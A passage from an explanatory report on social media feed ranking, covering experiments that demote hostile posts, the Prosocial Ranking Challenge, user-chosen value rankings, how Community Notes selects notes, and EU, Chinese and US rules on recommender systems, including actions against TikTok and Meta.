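This delayed the feed by about three seconds when a user first opened it. The extension did not delete any posts, so anyone who scrolled far enough would still reach the demoted ones. About three-quarters of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

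### Fewer hostile posts, or more

The 1,256 people who completed the study were American Democrats and Republicans, recruited in July and August 2024. The researchers ran two separate experiments, one reducing hostile posts and one adding them, each with its own control group. Both lasted ten days, but the feeds changed only for the last seven. In the first three days, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

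| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

A two-point change on a warmth scale is small, but Piccardi and colleagues equate it with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between Americans of different parties. The change was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval for the reduced feed of 0.15 to 4.06. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasts.

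The two changes to the feed had almost equal effects, although one altered far more posts than the other. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile without the changes. Removing 91% of those takes away about 15 posts, while increasing them by 23% adds only about four. Perhaps adding a few hostile posts has as much effect as removing many, particularly as the added posts came from the participant's own political side. But the margins of error are wide enough that the true effects could differ by a factor of two or more.

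Meta's 2020 experiments changed far more of what people saw and found no effect on polarisation. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, thinks the results differed because the experiments targeted different posts. Showing people fewer posts from their own side removes birthday photographs along with insults, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted the insults. This is plausible, but the platforms, years and participants also differed. Everyone in the X experiment used X in a browser and had a feed that was at least 5% political, so their feeds contained more hostility that could be removed than most users' feeds did.

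The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 version found no significant change in time on X, reposts or likes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, reporting on the published version, says that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. Daniel Gayo Avello, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks a link between hostile posts and engagement gives platforms a strong incentive to leave the problem alone. The 2024 data only partly support him, because political posts drew more engagement than other posts but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones.

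Moving posts by their content also means someone has to decide which content counts as hostile. The eight signs came from earlier research on threats to democracy, and one of them is the biased evaluation of politicised facts. A platform that used a language model to apply that test to millions of feeds would constantly be making political judgements. Participants in an experiment consent to this and can leave, but a platform would be choosing for all its users.

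### Five rankers on three platforms

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) invited anyone to submit a ranking algorithm to a panel of expert judges, with $60,000 in prizes. Testing each winner would cost about $50,000, mostly to recruit and pay participants. Three of the five algorithms tested came from the judging process, and the organisers chose the other two. Those two used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded those tests.

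Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Between September 2024 and February 2025, an extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people assigned to one of the five algorithms. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their normal feeds as a control group.

| Algorithm | What it did | Change in affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
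|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
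| Add News | Inserted news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, with an average fall of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. This was partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, which is less appealing than feeling warmer towards the other.

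This result is more consistent with the Meta experiments than the headlines suggest. Meta's chronological-feed study was not sensitive enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.027. The Challenge found such a small effect only by pooling five different treatments, and the evidence for it isn't overwhelming. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and even if the algorithms had no effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 40% of the time. The number of survey respondents also fell from 16,823 to 3,739 by the end, although the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

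The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Add News did not raise people's knowledge of the news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting, and that these two algorithms may have pushed out posts that people valued. The algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience, so it is the strongest candidate for further testing.

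### What re-ranking costs a platform

Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Added together, these changes amount to a small loss. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers' summary, has a title that is true of X but not of the three platforms combined. The rise on X matters for the argument about incentives because, if X's own ranking had already been the best possible for keeping people on the site, any outsider's change should have reduced their time there.

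Milder changes seem to reduce engagement less than removing posts does. In an earlier field experiment, an extension hid toxic posts completely, and average time on Facebook fell by about 10%. Stray and colleagues cite this result as evidence that toxic posts increase engagement. For an advertising company, a 10% drop in time spent would be a serious loss, while a drop of 0.37 minutes might be acceptable.

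A platform could also reduce hostility without classifying posts. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a "diversified extremity" algorithm for Bluesky, which limits how much politically extreme users influence the ranking. This addresses a problem that D'Ignazi and colleagues found on the news site they studied, where extreme readers had outsized influence.

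Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to the diversified feed, an engagement-based feed or a chronological one for eight weeks around the 2024 election. After the election, the engagement feed contained 57.3% more political posts than the chronological one. People with the diversified feed saw less toxic material than those with the engagement feed and enjoyed Bluesky about as much. A company using the diversified feed doesn't have to judge individual posts, which may make the rule easier to defend, but it does have to judge which users are extreme.

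All these experiments changed only the participants' feeds, so writers had no reason to adapt, and the results could be too low or too high. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because politicians and journalists who want attention would write more constructively. This is Clementson's supply effect, but with a beneficial result. Writers could also learn to please the classifier. If four signs of hostility trigger a demotion, a skilled propagandist will use three, and a personal story can make an attack look compassionate. Experiments on a few thousand readers can't show which response would be more common.

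### Ranking by values that users choose

One way to choose the new objective is to let each user set it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tests this with the 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used to study X. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranks posts by the sum of their weighted value scores instead of by clicks.

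Suppose a user sets the weight for caring to 1 and the weight for achievement to −0.5. A post about a volunteer nurse scores 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, so its total is 5 − 1 = 4. A post announcing a promotion scores 0 for caring and 6 for achievement, so its total is 0 − 3 = −3, and it goes to the bottom of the feed.

The researchers then compared the order that people created with X's order for the same posts, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of posts and checks whether both rankings put the same one first:

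τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Two identical rankings score 1 and two opposite ones score −1. If one ranking of four posts is A, B, C, D and the other is B, A, D, C, then four of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings and two are reversed, which gives (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The average score for the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values was 0.06. If there are no ties, about 53% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

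The researchers conclude that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. A tau near zero is not enough to establish this, because ordering posts by almost anything unrelated to engagement, such as their length, would give a similar result. It shows that the two objectives differ, but not that they conflict. Individual results ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so for some people the two orders were quite similar. All the posts also came from "For You", so they had already been selected for engagement before they were reordered.

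The experiment tested whether people could recognise their own choices. Each of 250 participants saw two unlabelled versions of their feed, one ranked by X and one ranked by their own slider settings, and was asked which was theirs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and people who had changed more than one were right 61.5% of the time. Among people who had changed more than one, accuracy did not differ significantly with the number of sliders changed.

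Some participants who could change all 19 settings complained of having too many options, while others who could change only a few found the limit frustrating. A page with 19 sliders gives people plenty of control in principle, but many will struggle to tell whether their changes worked. The researchers suggest letting people describe what they want in ordinary language, which would also allow conditions such as giving more weight to caring only in political posts.

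The experiment ran on a copy of X, not in people's daily feeds, so it didn't measure how much time or engagement a platform would lose. It also didn't test whether writers would add a line about family or nature to rank higher. A feed ranked by what its user asks for may also become narrower, as in Milli and colleagues' simulation. The researchers also warn that a government or company could use the same software to impose its own values on users.

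### Controls inside the apps

Several platforms have introduced simpler controls. In 2025 TikTok added sliders that change how often a person sees broad topics such as sport or travel, and that December Instagram began showing users the topics it had inferred from their behaviour and letting them add or remove some. In early 2026 Threads, Meta's rival to X, began letting users write requests to the algorithm in plain words. Bluesky goes furthest, letting users subscribe to feeds that other people designed or build their own with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze. Piccardi (2025) writes in *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media* that X is also moving towards user control.

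Topic controls are poorly suited to the harms in this research. Someone who asks for less politics will lose a calm explanation of a tax bill along with the insults, whereas Piccardi and colleagues left ordinary political posts where they were. A system that uses topics to infer interest can also keep ranking posts within each topic by engagement.

Controls also help only those who use them. Most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using X's default feed, although they could switch to the chronological one by changing tabs. Low use gives companies a reason to offer controls, because they can answer critics without changing most people's feeds. A better default would reach far more people, but the company would again be the one choosing the objective.

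### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, gives the choice to volunteers who disagree with each other. They write short notes correcting or adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. To join, volunteers need a verified phone number, an account more than six months old and a clean record, and they have to rate other people's notes before they can write any. The programme began as Birdwatch, and *Birdwatch* (2022) describes its early form.

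A plain vote would let the larger political side win every time. X's software instead tries to separate how helpful a note is from how much it pleases one side. It predicts each rating with this formula:

Predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency accounts for people who rate everything highly. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, so if a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The software starts with guesses for all these quantities, then adjusts them until the predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible. People who tend to approve of the same notes end up with similar viewpoints, even though nobody enters anyone's politics into the software.

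Suppose 90 left-leaning people (viewpoint −1) and 10 right-leaning people (viewpoint +1) rate two notes. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The average rating for all notes is 0.4, and none of these raters is unusually lenient or strict.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average rating from the right | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.9 | 0.9 |
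| Note's estimated viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's estimated helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For note 1, the model predicts ratings of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.0 from the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 from the right, which match the actual ratings exactly. It attributes the left's enthusiasm mostly to viewpoint, so the note gets a low helpfulness score. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Note 2 passes and note 1 fails, although the same share of people liked both.

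Agreement is only a proxy for accuracy. If one side refuses to accept a true correction, the note will fail just as a partisan note would, and this is most likely on the most divisive subjects. The method is better at preventing one side from using fact-checks to attack the other than at catching every falsehood.

A feed could apply the same principle to posts. The Challenge's Diverse Approval algorithm came closest to this, but it did not significantly reduce polarisation, and people spent less time on X. However, it relied on a language model to predict what average Republicans and Democrats would like. Actual ratings from both sides might work better, though few posts would collect enough of them.

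### Notes that arrive late

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) measured how the spread of 237,677 cascades, reposted more than 431 million times, changed when a note appeared. Notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

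Chuai and colleagues warn, however, that notes may come too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears, and the note prevents 62% of the rest, it prevents only about 12% of the total. The delay comes partly from the method. The model keeps its estimate of a note's helpfulness close to zero until enough ratings push it up, so even on a fast-moving post, a good note isn't shown until enough raters from both sides have rated it helpful.

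X has tried to speed this up. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that since late 2025, a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings once the main model has assessed them. The paper proposes publishing a note as soon as its evidence matches what the main model has accepted before. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) suggests giving more influence to raters whose judgements have tracked quality. Tested on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy on widely seen notes.

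### Raters who don't play fair

Publishing sooner makes cheating easier, because a group needs fewer accounts to change the result. Even honest volunteers tend to flag and criticise posts they disagree with. In simulations that *Needs More Ratings* cites, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Accounts could also pretend to agree across party lines to gain influence. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* ran X's published code on simulated raters, some of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes. It therefore shows a weakness in the method, but not how often anyone exploits it.

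Weighting raters by their record may help with this as well as with speed. In data where the researchers knew who the bad raters were, a randomly chosen good rater outscored a randomly chosen bad one more than 94% of the time. An attacker could still rate honestly for months and then misuse the influence gained, but that is slower and more expensive than opening new accounts.

### Why Meta copied Community Notes

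In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and replace them with a system like X's. It began testing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that spring, using X's published algorithm as a starting point. No company has adopted any of the experimental rankings described above as quickly, probably for reasons that have little to do with the size of the effect. Volunteers write the notes for free, and the company doesn't have to say what is true. It can also keep ranking posts by engagement, because the formula is used only to select notes.

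Meta's version is weaker than the programme it replaced in one respect. Facebook showed a post to fewer people when Meta's partners rated it false, but it doesn't do this when a post gets a note. A note can reduce a post's spread only if people read it and decide not to share the post.

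## Laws on recommender systems in Europe, China and the United States

Meta adopted its version of Community Notes by choice, but governments now impose some rules on ranking. These rules differ in how directly they affect a feed's ranking objectives. The European Union requires large platforms to explain their recommender systems and reduce their risks. China also tells platforms what to promote. In the United States, most limits come from courts, state laws and settlements, including one that Meta reached with 47 states in August 2026.

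| | EU: Digital Services Act | China: 2022 provisions | US: Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed without personalisation | At least one option on very large platforms | Option to switch personalisation off | Option for under-18s, which parents can make the default |
| Explanation of the ranking | Main parameters, for users | Basic principles, for users, and a file for the regulator | Not a main term |
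| What to rank higher | No general rule, but platforms must reduce the risks they create | Officially approved content | No rule |

### Europe: disclosure and the option without profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires all but the smallest online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and explain why some matter more than others, but they don't have to publish the weights. Twitter could probably have met this duty in 2023 by telling users that replies counted for more than likes, without saying by how much. A regulator can easily check whether the explanation exists, but publishing it doesn't change what the system optimizes for.

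The EU places the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. This duty is easy to test. If two accounts in the same place follow the same people but have different viewing histories, the option without profiling should show them the same posts.

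The option doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world. A user who switches to it from the normal feed sees videos selected by other people's engagement instead of their own viewing history, and the most active users may have the most influence.

The DSA doesn't require platforms to publish how many people choose the option without profiling, so evidence is scarce. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 24% of participants were already using X's chronological feed, but that figure is a rough guide at best, because the participants were in the United States and X puts that feed one tap away. Fewer people would probably find an option in a settings menu.

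Some apps also failed to remember users' choice of feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram returned users to the personalised feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The court ordered Meta to make the alternative easier for Dutch users to reach and to keep them on it, but did not change the default feed. Meta said it would appeal.

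### Europe: assessing and reducing risks

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) could change what recommender systems optimize for. Each year, a very large platform must assess the "systemic risks" that its service creates or worsens, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental health. It must then reduce them by reasonable, proportionate and effective means, which can include changing its recommender system. The DSA doesn't specify what platforms should rank first, whereas the Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers from favoring their own products and services in rankings.

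The platforms carry out the first assessment themselves. Slaughter and May, a law firm, compares this to self-incrimination, because a company that earns money from engagement has to explain how its platform harms users. The firm would expect the law or official guidance to define the relevant risks more clearly. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) also finds gaps in the first official overview of these risks, which a board of national regulators based on two rounds of platforms' reports.

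According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok acknowledges in its assessment for 2025 that repeatedly seeing similar videos can harm people even when no single video breaks its rules. But it puts this risk in a broad category with overuse and social comparison, and rates the category as a whole as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

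TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is to avoid showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The company doesn't say how much repetition it allows. To support the lower rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this is the wrong evidence, because dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules. Removals don't show whether people still get repeated videos on the same theme.

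A better measure would be how often, and for how long, users receive harmful runs of similar videos. A regulator would also have to measure total exposure, because TikTok could break up the runs without showing fewer of these videos. If 30 of the next 100 videos in a teenager's feed were about dieting, TikTok could space them out so that no two appeared together, but the teenager would still see all 30.

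### The case against TikTok's "For You" feed

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*. On 6 November 2026, the Commission reached preliminary findings on rabbit holes. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image.

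*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators examined internal documents and about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, focusing on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that dispersion didn't work, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based ranking.

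Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want. This would require TikTok to change its recommender's objective rather than only explain it. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can challenge them before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

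The case for dropping viewing time is that people may keep watching videos that upset them, as Lerman's argument about automatic responses would predict. But using explicit preferences would not fully solve the problem, because TikTok would still have to predict most of them from behaviour, including viewing time, and someone with an eating disorder might ask for dieting videos. Limiting that user's total exposure would help more than measuring preferences differently.

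Nobody outside the Commission and TikTok can yet judge how strong the evidence is. Officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't design their systems to pass the tests. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents independent researchers from repeating them.

TikTok may have better data. Martin cites a Bloomberg report about an internal review, which found that TikTok had withheld safeguards against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. Comparing this group with other users could show whether the safeguards reduced exposure, but TikTok obtained that evidence by leaving some vulnerable users without them. US senators have demanded answers about a 16-year-old in the group who died by suicide.

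The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from recommending content to children solely on the basis of engagement signals. Because of the word "solely", a company could comply by giving survey answers a small weight in its additive score and still rank mainly by engagement.

### Other European cases and data for researchers

In earlier findings against TikTok, ranking was one part of a wider complaint. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, February 2026) listed the "highly personalised recommender system" alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. In July 2026, the Commission said TikTok should stop recommending minors' posts to other users through "For You", according to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, a notice from Malta's data protection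 regulator (IDPC).

In the same month, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta's Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). In January 2026 it had extended an older investigation of X to cover the risks from X's recommender system, including the move to a model based on Grok. X has already been fined under the DSA, but not for its ranking. Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026) says the €120 million fine, imposed in December 2025, was for breaches of transparency rules.

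These cases move slowly. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* counts 58 formal requests for information. Recommender systems were the second most common subject, after risk assessment. Fifteen requests led to investigations, and only three of those had closed by the time of the count, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

One of X's breaches was making it hard for researchers to obtain public data. The DSA entitles qualifying researchers to very large platforms' public data, such as posts and their view counts. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. Platforms can object if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

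Researchers could use this right to answer questions that outside audits can't. For example, X's predictions for real users would show whether its political tilt comes from predicted engagement. Access to existing data still wouldn't let researchers randomly assign people to a new feed. Companies have been slow to comply even with the simpler duty to share public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found both TikTok and Meta in breach of that duty.

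### China's 2022 provisions

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. The provisions cover social media, search, shopping and the software that assigns orders to delivery riders.

Chinese law requires companies to tell users when they recommend by algorithm and to explain the basic principles. Companies must also offer results that don't depend on the user's personal characteristics, or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, which must take effect immediately. Users can also delete the tags an app uses to describe their interests. These rights also cover smaller platforms, while the European right to a feed without profiling applies only to the largest ones.

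In China, a company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to register it within ten working days of launching the service. The company must state the type of algorithm and its uses, and submit its own safety assessment. The regulator published the first 30 entries in August 2022, from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The public summaries are general and leave out the weights, so users learn far less from registration than the government does.

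The provisions also forbid companies from using people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Chinese customers had long complained that shopping and travel apps charged regulars more than newcomers. Suppose an app offers the same hotel room for 380 yuan to a new customer and 420 yuan to a regular one. Two friends can discover the difference by comparing phones, but the company can call the lower price a new-customer discount, leaving officials to decide whether the difference is reasonable.

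From November 2024 to February 2025, China's internet regulator ran a campaign against several abuses of algorithms, including "information cocoons". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised this term, which means much the same as "filter bubbles". The regulator told platforms to stop pushing large amounts of very similar content and to stop forcing users to choose interest tags. In 2025 Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, published an explanation of its ranking that described a form of additive score.

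Douyin's explanation doesn't show that its feed became more varied. To find out, outside researchers would need to compare the mix of videos people saw before and after the campaign, preferably with a measure such as the entropy that Holtz and colleagues used at Spotify. The provisions give them no right to that data. Fines under the provisions are small, at up to 100,000 yuan, but the regulator can also order a service to stop updating its content, which would cost a large platform far more.

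The same provisions require platforms to uphold "mainstream values" and show content that fits them in prominent places, including home pages, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows. In practice, this means material that the authorities approve of. China intervenes in the objective more directly than the EU does, because it specifies which content platforms should promote. The duty applies regardless of predicted engagement and even when a user switches personalisation off.

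This requirement also limits what the campaign against information cocoons can achieve. If a platform replaces ten comedy videos with four on sport, three on science and three official news reports, the feed covers more subjects, but the user may still hear only one political view. Variety measured by topic would increase even if the platform had removed every dissenting opinion.

### The United States: whether ranking is speech

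China's rule on approved content, or anything close to it, could not survive in the United States because the First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate speech. Platforms argue that ranking is speech, like a newspaper editor's choice of front-page stories. State governments reply that software for keeping people on an app is a product feature rather than speech.

The leading US decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that restricted large platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. In a footnote, the Court left open whether this protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

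Most feeds combine ranking by engagement with judgements about content. X's main ranking weights apply to actions such as replies and reports, while its filters and other rules can reflect judgements about content. A company that calls its ranking a neutral prediction of what users want may therefore weaken its claim that the ranking is its own speech. Demoting hostile posts, as Piccardi and colleagues did with an extension, is much closer to an editorial decision, so a law against that kind of ranking would face a stronger First Amendment objection than a law against ranking by engagement.

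California's law on "addictive feeds" restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand while the case continued, reasoning that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. The court blocked a separate rule about showing minors the number of likes on a post. In a complaint that November, Meta (2025) asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing the feed restrictions against the company.

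### Whether platforms answer for what they recommend

Someone harmed by a recommendation might sue the platform even if the government can't regulate its ranking. In the United States, Section 230 generally bars claims that treat a platform as the publisher of other people's posts. Courts disagree about whether recommending a post counts as publishing it or as the platform's own conduct.

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 230 protected Facebook against claims that its algorithms had helped Hamas by recommending the group's content. The Supreme Court declined to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about YouTube recommendations and Islamic State, because the claim would probably fail anyway. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, decided the same day, the Court held that platforms didn't aid a terrorist attack merely by running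 recommendation algorithms that treated Islamic State content like any other.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), however, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting it. The court reasoned that if ranking is the platform's own speech, as *Moody* suggests, it isn't information from someone else, which is all that Section 230 covers. An appeals court in Virginia disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). It rejected a claim that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise the gunman in a 2015 attack on a church in Charleston, reasoning that arranging posts is part of publishing them.

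Under the reasoning in *Anderson*, a company cannot claim its ranking as its own speech and then deny responsibility for the result. But a newspaper that selects readers' letters both expresses its own judgement and publishes other people's words. A platform that ranks posts could do both too, and Congress wrote Section 230 to protect publishers' choices about other people's material.

States have had more success with claims about how apps are designed. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta* credits a ruling that let the state pursue Meta over how it designs and operates its products. New Mexico won a trial against Meta in 2026, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

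Liability can give a company a reason to change its objective, much as a negative weight on reports does. However, a jury decides the cost years later and usually doesn't specify what a safer ranking would be. A detailed settlement gives clearer instructions. Companies might respond to liability by improving the feed, or by removing harmless posts on any subject that could lead to a lawsuit.

### Meta's settlement with the states

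Eight days after a trial began in Oakland, a federal judge approved a settlement of claims that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children using them compulsively and had misled the public about the risks. The judge entered the settlement on 26 August 2026, and it took effect the next day (Rijo, 2026, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*). Meta denied liability.

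Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. According to EPIC, a privacy group, Meta will owe about 30% of this only if TikTok and YouTube accept matching restrictions and make payments of their own. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains that the higher figure of about $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas.

Few of the terms concern ranking:

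- Users under 18 must have the option of a chronological feed without personalisation.
- They must also be able to turn off autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.
- Parents can make either setting the default for their child.
- Meta has to maintain, review and improve its existing safety measures for content shown to teenagers.

The settlement with Meta covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, but not Florida or New Mexico. It gives adults no new right to a chronological feed, and teenagers will keep a personalised feed unless they or their parents change the setting. Meta can therefore keep ranking most feeds by predicted engagement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists an independent auditor with broad access to information, so the states should be able to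 find out whether the chronological option works as promised.

Giving parents control of the default could have more effect than the European option, which depends on each user finding a switch. But it also relies on parents to act, and on Meta to identify which users are under 18. The 2020 election experiment tested a chronological feed only on adults, so it can't show how such a feed would affect teenagers' mental health.

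Settlements can also go further than legislation. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports concerns that some of the Meta settlement's terms would be unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. For instance, Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers, although an appeals court had blocked California's rule on the same subject. Meta can give up a right it could have defended in court, but its decision doesn't bind TikTok, YouTube or X.

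Meta has six months from the effective date to make the product changes, so there can't be evidence of their effects before 2027. The most useful study would compare teenagers randomly offered the chronological feed as a default with others who have to look for it. The 2022 housing-ad settlement gave the reviewer a numerical limit on what Meta's system delivered, but California's summary of the new settlement contains no similar limit on how much harmful material the personalised feed can show a teenager.
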